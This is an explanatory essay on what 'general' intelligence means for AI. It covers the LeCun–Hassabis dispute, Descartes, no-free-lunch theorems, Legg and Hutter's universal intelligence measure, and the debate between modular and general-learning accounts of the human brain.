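# Can one AI system match human versatility? What makes general intelligence general

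## The question and the terms it is argued in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities range about as widely as a person's, but people disagree about exactly what the term requires.

In one week, a country vet might cut a tumour out of a dog, deliver a calf with ropes, and clear a fallen tree from a lane with a farmer's loader, a machine she has driven perhaps twice before. She might also file her taxes, tell an old man that his cat is dying, learn to use a new ultrasound scanner from its manual, and help her daughter prove a theorem about circles for homework. She does all of this with one brain, and her neighbours would find none of it remarkable.

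What would a machine have to do to match her? A program that did her taxes faultlessly would cover only one evening of her week. A collection of programs, with one for tax, another for reading scans and so on, would cover more of it, though people could reasonably argue over whether the collection is one machine. Another system might handle everything she does at a desk but be unable to hold a scalpel. A fourth might operate very well after studying ten thousand recorded operations, but need ten thousand recorded scans before it could use the new scanner. AI researchers disagree about all these cases, and they often use the word "general" to mean different things.

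### The quarrel of December 2025

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* records a public argument on this question between two of the best-known people in the field. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans are bad at because we lack the memory to search through possible moves as a computer does. LeCun had made the same complaint in an earlier talk at Columbia University, where, Columbia Engineering reported, he added that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine.

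Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is ability across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could in principle simulate, and most of those are unlike anything a person will ever meet. Hassabis did not claim that the brain has this ability, and he granted, citing the no-free-lunch theorem (a mathematical result on the limits of any single learning method), that a finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that a general architecture, given enough time, memory and data, can learn anything computable, in the sense that a Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He counted both human brains and today's large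 AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was impressed that people invented it at all, and jumbo jets too, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and his co-authors answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they have mixed up the two ideas and argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They say that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

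The two camps disagree about less than their tone suggests. Both accept that a finite brain must favour some problems over others. Hassabis uses "general" to describe what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun looks at what it can do with the time and memory it has. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, so a claim about it means little unless the speaker specifies that range.

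Companies have since made large claims with the word. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he believed the model met the bar. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". The two opinions are compatible. People can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, if they differ on the range AGI must cover.

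### Descartes and the separate organs

The argument is older than computers. In part five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways to tell them from real people. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, or even cry out when somebody touched it in a certain spot, but Descartes could not conceive of one that arranged words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second was range. Such machines might do several things as well as people do, perhaps better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show that they acted only from the arrangement of their "organs", meaning their working parts. He compared animals, which outdo us in some actions but not in others, to a clock, which is only wheels and springs yet keeps time more accurately than any person.

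Descartes supported the point about range by arguing that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. Because life presents an enormous variety of situations, a machine able to cope with all of them would need more parts than anyone could fit inside it. A person needs only reason, which he called "a universal instrument". He called the all-round machine "morally impossible", which at the time meant too improbable to take seriously, rather than contradictory. His argument therefore rested partly on an estimate of how much machinery can fit in a body, which could go out of date.

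Descartes's first step, that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, is false of a programmable computer. Its behaviour can change while its parts stay the same, because the instructions for that behaviour are stored in memory as data, which anyone can replace. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine of this kind can do whatever any other computing machine does, if it is given a description of that machine. The same laptop can play chess and do the accounts without being rewired.

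But part of Descartes's challenge survives. A universal machine can run any program, but somebody still has to come up with the program. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote a separate one for each kind of job, much as Descartes thought a machine would need a separate organ for each action. A laptop with a chess program and a tax program is general in about the way a drawer of tools is. For many jobs, such as delivering a calf, nobody knows how to write down the steps, and software doesn't supply the hands. The remaining question is whether one program can do the work of all the separate ones, including jobs its makers never thought of.

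### Models, agents and benchmarks

The current candidates for general intelligence are programs that developers train rather than write line by line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often one created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with parameters that produce nonsense. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers then usually freeze the parameters and put the model to use.

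A specialist system is a model that learns one job. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but can't help with unrelated tasks such as taxes. Its database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide that variety must be.

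The best-known general-purpose models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Next-word prediction is a single narrow task, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks it is special because a model has to learn something about tax to guess the next word of a tax guide well, and text covers nearly every subject. He even says that AGI arrived with the early language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This is a minority view, but it is hard to fault if "general" refers only to range.

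A language model by itself only turns input into output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Software around the model, known as a harness, gives it the goal and a view of the situation, such as a screenshot. The model outputs an action, perhaps a click or a command. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done or the agent gives up. OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra worked roughly this way, and in one of them the model did a task from the vet's week, filling out a tax return from an official income form.

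Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, measures how well a model operates a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's score as 72.6 per cent, at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Those figures are good evidence of how well the models operate computers. Anyone who uses them to measure generality is drawing a conclusion about a much larger range of tasks, and has to specify that range and explain why the benchmark's tasks represent it.

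### Three questions that people run together

*Doing a task, or learning to do it.* Being "able" to do a task can mean being able to do it now or being able to learn it. The vet could not use the scanner on Wednesday morning, but she had learned to by bedtime, so that morning she was able only in the second sense. OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard quotes, uses the first sense when it reserves the name AGI for systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is about learning. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to judge systems by learning, partly because they can measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task, whereas judging systems by what they can already do requires an ever-growing set of tests.

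Current models look much stronger on the first count than on the second. A model can read the scanner's manual in seconds and answer questions about it. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* explains that models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. The Decoder reported that he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

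Learning speeds are hard to compare fairly. In November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, LeCun asked why this supposed superintelligence still could not drive a car anywhere and in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply, that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

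People also disagree about whether general intelligence includes physical tasks or only mental ones. In his post, LeCun also said that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training. He had made a similar argument at Davos in January, saying that language models succeed because "language is easy" and that the physical world is the hard part (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Hassabis's definition of AGI covers all the *cognitive* capabilities humans have. Goldfeder and colleagues object that such wording seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. OpenAI's charter has the opposite problem, because "economically valuable work", taken literally, includes driving a crane and delivering a calf. Yet the company's launch demonstrations of Astra took place on a computer.

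The line between physical and cognitive tasks is blurry. A vet delivering a calf works out by touch which leg she is holding and what to do about it, so it would be strange to call the task purely physical. Still, a system could have all her knowledge of calving and no means of using it, and a definition of general intelligence should make clear whether such a system qualifies.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general intelligence into four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Bats navigate by echo and most people can't, so echolocation falls within the first scope but not the third. Parents help their children with geometry homework without being paid, so a definition based on paid work could exclude it.

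"What humans can do" also has two readings, and speakers switch between them. It may mean the range of one person or the range of the species. Hassabis means the species. At Davos he said that AGI must show all human cognitive capabilities, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Our vet would fail that test, and so would everyone else, because nobody excels at physics, painting and everything else. A machine that passed would be more versatile than any person who has ever lived, so the test is much harder than matching the vet's week of work.

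How well a system performs is also separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. When a new model does something spectacular in mathematics, its performance has improved in one area, but its range may not have changed.

The broadest scope covers every computable task, however remote from human life. Hassabis accused LeCun of assuming this scope without saying so. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as a goal because no system with finite resources could do well across so many tasks. Hassabis did not call for it either, and he conceded that practical systems must specialise.

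## Whether any system can be good at every task

Hassabis's concession rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. LeCun and his co-authors go further and conclude from the theorem that a truly general system can't exist. A small case of the theorem is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so makes it easier to see how much the theorem supports either view.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) covers a very broad class of search problems. Each problem has a finite set of options, such as wing shapes for an aircraft, and a function f that gives each option a score from a finite list. A search algorithm tries an option, receives its score, and uses the scores so far to choose an untried option. It has no other information about f.

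The theorem compares any two such algorithms, a and b:

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a's first m tries on the function f produce exactly the list of scores d. Both sums run over every possible f and count each equally, which assumes that all functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, each list of scores comes up as often for a as for b, so any measure of success that depends only on the scores has the same average for both, even if a is carefully designed and b picks at random.

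Three boxes in a row each hold a 0 or a 1. There are eight ways to fill them, each of which is a function that assigns a value to every box. The aim is to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. If we leave out the case with no 1, the number of tries is as follows.

| Contents | Tries from the left | Tries from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
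| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 11, so either order takes 11/7 tries on average, or about 1.57. Starting in the middle gives the same average, and so does any rule for choosing the next box based on what the searcher has seen, because an open box gives no information about the closed ones. Of the eight functions, half of those that still fit what the searcher has seen have a 1 in the next box and half have a 0.

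Now suppose the numbers never decrease from left to right. Apart from 000, only 001, 011 and 111 are left. Searching from the right finds a 1 on the first try every time, while searching from the left takes three, two and one tries, an average of two. Searching from the right is now twice as fast because it suits the problems that occur.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie when the functions in a set are equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the boxes of any function in it gives a function that is also in the set. The sorted set does not meet this condition, since it contains 001 but not 100. By their formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets that can be made from the eight functions meet it, and the share shrinks extremely fast as problems get bigger. They also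 prove that a set does not meet the condition if there is a limit on how sharply the score can change between neighbouring options. Many real problems have such a limit, since a wing one millimetre longer flies much like the original. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem does not hold except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert and Macready acknowledged in the original paper that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions. They warned that a pattern doesn't help unless the algorithm's designer knows what it is. Someone who knows that the boxes are in order, but not in which direction, has no reason to start from the right. If the numbers never increase from left to right, starting from the right takes two tries on average and starting from the left takes one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No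 Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that all algorithms again perform equally well if we average over all possible ways of making some functions likelier than others. So the theorem allows an algorithm to do well on real-world problems, but only if someone or something fits it to them.

### The same limit on learning

Wolpert had earlier proved a version for learning from examples, which is closer to what AI models do. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates it with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the problem is to predict from these examples what it does to 0.

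Most people would guess 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit those three examples, and they split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0. One of these rules, a cubic formula, gives 9. The examples give us no reason to prefer the simpler rule, because both rules fit them perfectly. That preference is an inductive bias, an assumption that a learner brings to the data, and a learner with no inductive bias can only guess.

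Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of simple rules is not enough to justify preferring them. Past problems are themselves examples, and if all possible sequences of problems count equally, knowing the past ones doesn't help predict the next. Evolution has the same limitation. The paper imagines a population of creatures that each follow a fixed rule, with every possible rule equally common at the start. Each day, only those that answer a test correctly survive. After three days all the survivors are right about the three numbers tested so far, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Evolution can favour rules that generalise only if such rules were more common than others to begin with.

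### The argument against general AI

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorem to argue against AGI in a podcast interview quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards said that because no learning algorithm can beat all the others on all tasks, every algorithm must be either good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. He concluded that if AGI means a system that is "literally good at anything", it is mathematically impossible.

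Richards limited the argument himself. The proof covers all possible tasks, he said, including "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people care about, he had no proof, only an intuition that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of them but not at everything we might want. He allowed that a system could be as general as a human, and perhaps more so. But he doubted that any single system would predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. In the summary of *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, the interviewer attributes to him the view that a truly general AI would be impossible even if we counted only economically valuable tasks. The theorem does not support that stronger claim.

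Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy for learning will do better by using it on a finite set of tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, because in the second case each task's share approaches zero.

This assumes that each task needs its own share of effort. But a child who spends a few weeks learning long multiplication can then, given enough paper, multiply any of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, because the same method works for all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though they warn that it can also do harm. How much the tasks have in common depends on the tasks themselves and can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorem.

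The theorem applies to people as well as machines. Averaged evenly over all functions, a human brain does no better than chance, yet the vet can do the varied work her job requires. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine with her range.

Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from the word "general". He uses it to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "without exception", as in a general proof. He also thinks Richards was picturing a system that must already have every skill. A person who needs to predict protein shapes can download AlphaFold, and a sufficiently able one might read the literature and invent it. Working out how to build a system that predicts protein shapes has much in common with working out how to build one that directs traffic, even though the tasks themselves are very different. Byrnes asks whether the mathematician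 John von Neumann, given thirty years and a computing cluster, could have built a state-of-the-art system for predicting protein shapes, and answers "maybe".

### Why one learner can suit many real tasks

If real tasks have patterns in common, one learner with the right bias could do well on a great many of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence that real tasks do share patterns in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

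Nearly all possible data resembles the coin tosses. At most one string of digits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An even average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, on which nobody could learn anything. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data is different by using trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in a range of real datasets. In most cases, the compressed answers and the network together took up far less space than a plain list of the answers, which would be practically impossible if the answers were random.

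The researchers then tested whether a model designed for one kind of data has a bias that also suits another. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged each row as a small picture, and gave the results to networks designed to recognise images. The tables were not laid out like photographs, but the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on the networks' error on new cases. Language models also assigned higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, even before training, when their parameters were random.

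This is good evidence that one kind of learner can serve many subjects, but not that a single trained model can excel at all of them at once. It also doesn't refute the theorem. Wolpert had already objected that earlier attempts to refute it with this kind of mathematics simply assumed that some functions are more likely than others. Goldblum and colleagues make the same assumption, but they support it with measurements.

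Ebtekar and colleagues point out the further difficulty that what counts as "simple" depends on the language of description. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it for somebody who has a copy. They propose that a learner should favour explanations that are short given all the information it already has. They prove that an ideal learner of this kind falls far behind a rival only if the rival's program already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run the ideal learner, and they consider the evidence that current AI models roughly approximate it still preliminary.

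### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A measure of ability across all environments has to count some environments more than others. Besides the no-free-lunch problem there is a plainer reason, given in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007): there are infinitely many environments, and an even average over all of them doesn't exist. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the weights by simplicity. Their measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

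Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is whatever is taking the test. It acts in an environment, μ, which returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at a fixed amount, say 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the cap.

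Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1024. An agent that gets full marks in the first and nothing in the second scores 0.125, while an agent with the opposite results scores just under 0.001. The second agent would need full marks in 128 ten-bit environments to match the first agent's score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the simplest problems get very heavy weight.

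Universal intelligence gives very little weight to ordinary human tasks. If the shortest program that simulates a difficult calving were a million bits long, the task's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent could lose every calf without any visible change in its score. The measure is coherent, but it doesn't measure the kind of versatility a vet has.

Goldfeder and colleagues also apply their objection about finite resources to this definition. The objection is fair if the goal is to perform well in all computable environments. But the measure doesn't require this when used as a scale, since any agent gets some score, and one with modest resources can get much of the available total from simple environments.

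Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment. To confirm K, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. A researcher can find a short program and so put an upper limit on K, but can't in general prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter name this as the measure's main drawback.

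K also depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine that runs the programs. Programmers can translate between two languages by adding an interpreter of fixed length, which hardly matters when the programs are long and only their lengths are of interest. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is in the exponent, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. A language with a built-in three-bit command for "simulate a difficult calving" would give calving a weight of 1/8, which could completely change the ranking of agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial" and cites 2015 work by Jan Leike and Hutter. The choice also affects which agent ranks first. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which predicts its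 environment using the same preference for short programs, has the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

### What Turing machines say about brains

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't depend on any such average. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and add that in practice humans handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

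Hassabis has the stronger case on the first point. A Turing machine follows simple written rules, one step at a time, on an unlimited tape. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same rules. This doesn't require the brain itself to be computable, which is a more contentious claim. The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, and rejects the argument that since brains are physical and physical systems are computable, a computer could do whatever a brain does. Even if the essay is right, a person can still work through a program by hand.

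Following a procedure is different from learning one, though, which is a problem for Hassabis's claim that a brain could learn anything computable. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an old argument that no computable learner can master every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit, 0 or 1, in a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output the digit it didn't predict. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, and giving it more time, memory or data won't help.

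If brains are nothing more than Turing machines, then some computable sequence defeats every human being in this way. Hassabis could still make a weaker claim, that for any computable task there is some set of instructions that would enable a person to do it. That is true if the person has unlimited time and paper, but whoever wrote the instructions had to find the method. A popular argument about neural networks has a similar gap. It holds that they can learn anything because a large enough network can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues note that histograms, simple bar charts of data, can do the same, though nobody considers them generally intelligent.

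The "sliver" reply is also correct. Suppose a rule takes the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gives a yes or a no. There are 2^100 possible sets of answers, so storing an arbitrary rule of this kind takes 2^100 bits, or more than 10^30. That is more than any brain, or all the world's computers combined, could hold.

But nearly all the rules we can't hold are patternless tables, like the coin tosses, and we lose nothing by missing them. The reply is stronger for tasks that have short descriptions but are still hard. Chess is one, which is why LeCun likes it as an example. Planning is another. Goldfeder and colleagues cite proofs that finding a plan can become intractable in the worst case, even for problems that are easy to state. Such limits apply to every physical system, including any future AI, though a faster machine will reach them later than a person does.

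### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time, memory and practice. A claim of generality has to specify all four. The agent must then meet nine conditions, which include reaching a passing score on all but a small fraction of the tasks, improving on new tasks through experience of earlier ones, and keeping up its performance when the tasks change slightly.

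His first theorem is that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution and fail under another. The proof uses one task the agent does well and another it does badly, makes each the only task in its own distribution, and sets the pass marks between the agent's two scores. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show that the agent's status would change between two distributions anyone would seriously propose.

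The mix of tasks in a test can determine whether a system counts as broad enough. Suppose a system can do all of a vet's desk work but none of her physical work, and the rule is that it may fail at most 5 per cent of tasks. If physical jobs make up 4 per cent of the test, the system meets the condition on breadth. If they make up half, as they easily might in her week, it fails by a wide margin.

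Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's AGI status, but his proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. With a 5 per cent allowance, an agent that never failed before would keep its status until the tasks it fails made up more than 5 per cent of the new mix. A very small change would be enough only for an agent already close to the limit. An agent with a failure rate of 4.9 per cent, for example, would lose its status if a little over 0.1 per cent of the mix shifted to tasks it fails. His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, because the last step of the proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

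The paper's boldest result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about their behavior. The theorem depends on some programs running forever. If every agent has to finish within a fixed time and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle find the answer by running the agent on every task. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure that is right about all agents, so researchers may still be able to settle the question for a particular agent.

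## How general human ability is

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans look general only because we choose the tasks and the pass marks to suit ourselves. We list things that people do well, such as planning, walking and abstract thought, call that list general, and then cite ourselves as the best example of generality. They consider this circular and point to tasks that make us look like specialists.

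### The case that people are specialists

Computers have had far more trouble with some things that people find easy, such as walking, than with some that people find hard, such as chess. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Goldfeder and colleagues explain it by evolution. Our ancestors needed to move around to survive but didn't need to play chess, so evolution refined only the first ability.

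Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, make a similar point about vision. Seeing your mother walk across a room takes separate circuits for shape, motion, direction, distance and colour, and others that recognise the moving object as a person and the face as hers. Further circuits resolve any conflicts between them, but you are aware only of your mother walking.

The paradox is good evidence that effort is a poor guide to how complicated a task is. It is weaker evidence that evolution built in the skills we find easy, because practice also makes tasks feel easy. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, estimates that a three-month-old baby has already had four million waking seconds (more than 1,100 hours) to learn from.

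Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best programs. They note that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. In their view, he seems good because we compare him with other people, most of whom are much worse.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a person can learn any task to the highest possible level, but it concerns performance rather than range. If the pass mark for every task is the best machine's score, arithmetic and chess both fall outside the human range. The range then shrinks whenever somebody releases better software, although people can still do everything they could do before.

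Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, makes a similar argument without comparing people to machines. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* quotes him saying that fully general minds would be as good at coding as at football or running. People do seem to be uneven in this way, but it is hard to say how uneven, because coding and running have no common scale.

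Other animals also have senses that people lack. Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example, though some blind people have learned to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) cites brain scans by Thaler and colleagues in which these people processed the echoes mainly in the area that sighted people use for vision. They echolocate far less well than bats, and training would not let them hear most bats' calls, which are too high for human ears. But a cheap detector can lower the calls to a pitch people can hear. Often the limit is in the sense organ, and equipment can overcome it.

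### Skills that evolution never selected for

People have also learned many things their distant ancestors had no use for. Writing is roughly five thousand years old, calculus less than four hundred, and powered flight not much over a hundred. According to Cosmides and Tooby, even fairly simple evolutionary changes can take tens of thousands of years. The brain is therefore very unlikely to have evolved specifically for reading or landing an aeroplane.

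Cosmides and Tooby accept this. They describe learning mathematics, driving and using computers as by-products of abilities that evolved for something else. Walking on two legs, for example, required excellent balance, which also lets people skateboard and surf.

This is convincing for skateboarding, which is close to walking, but less so for quantum mechanics, which is very different from anything our ancestors met. Byrnes can see how a learner might come to understand quantum mechanics using simple, general principles, such as that things are often made of other things, but not how it could do so using a hugely complicated set of special mechanisms.

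Cosmides and Tooby's chapter *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* offers a partial explanation of human versatility, borrowed from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James. James thought people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. Each instinct deals with one kind of problem, and linking them widens the range of problems a person can solve. Ten circuits that could work in any combination would give 1,023 combinations. But something has to select the useful ones for each new problem, and whatever does that begins to look like a general ability.

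### Purpose-built parts or a general learner

Both sides agree that people can learn calculus but disagree about what kind of brain makes this possible. Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists largely of specialised parts, or modules, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who helped to popularise this view, compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*.

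Cosmides and Tooby argue from engineering that different problems need different mechanisms. The heart pumps blood and the liver removes poisons, and neither could do the other's job. Similarly, a woman who chose a mate with the circuits she uses to choose food might choose a huge chocolate bar. They add that a mind with no built-in assumptions would learn very little, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this second argument, though the built-in assumptions could be broad enough to suit many subjects.

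Much of Cosmides and Tooby's evidence comes from babies. Within ten minutes of birth, babies turn their heads and eyes towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions. At two and a half months, they seem surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. Cosmides and Tooby also cite conditions that affect some abilities far more than others. In their account, a child with autism may have a normal IQ but be unable to work out what other people believe, while children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have severe learning difficulties but are good at this. These descriptions date from the 1990s and simplify two conditions that vary widely.

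The rival account attributes most of human versatility to learning. Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the head. These regions produce nothing useful at first, like a neural network with random parameters, and improve through experience. The much smaller brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and supply drives such as hunger. The learning regions' learning rules and large-scale wiring are also innate, so Byrnes doesn't regard these regions as blank slates.

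One reason to believe him is that the cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, even though different areas deal with vision, language, movement and planning. Similar tissue could do such different jobs if it applied one learning method to different inputs. The areas do differ in some ways, such as the number of cell layers, and one study distinguished 180 of them. Byrnes compares these differences to different settings of a single algorithm.

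An experiment on ferrets supports the same conclusion. As Cannell describes it, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and worked almost as well as normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests that crude surgery might explain the shortfall. Another possible explanation is that the area was already partly specialised for sound.

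Another argument is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It holds less than a gigabyte, or about eight billion bits, while the adult cerebellum has some 50 billion cells of one type alone. Even if the genome described nothing else, it would have less than a fifth of a bit per cell. But it could still contain compact rules for building specialised circuits, so this argument doesn't rule out modules.

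A reader commenting on Cannell's essay objects that specialised brain regions are in much the same places across people, and even across species, and that damage to one can take away a single ability, such as recognising faces. But a general learner could produce the same pattern. If the nerves from the eyes always lead to the same area, that area will learn to process vision in everyone, and an injury there will damage whatever it has learned.

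Abilities that appear before a baby has had any chance to learn are better evidence for modules, so the newborn experiments are important. Byrnes warns that some of their results may be wrong. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Babies may also learn in the womb, and the brainstem, which Byrnes agrees is largely innate, may control some early behaviour. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he says there is some evidence that the brainstem has a detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, so a face sets it off.

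Byrnes therefore proposes a compromise, with modules in the brainstem and hypothalamus and general learning almost everywhere else. This fits the evidence from newborns quite well, though he admits he doesn't know which of those experiments to trust. He is confident in the idea but says almost nobody in neuroscience has seriously worked through its consequences.

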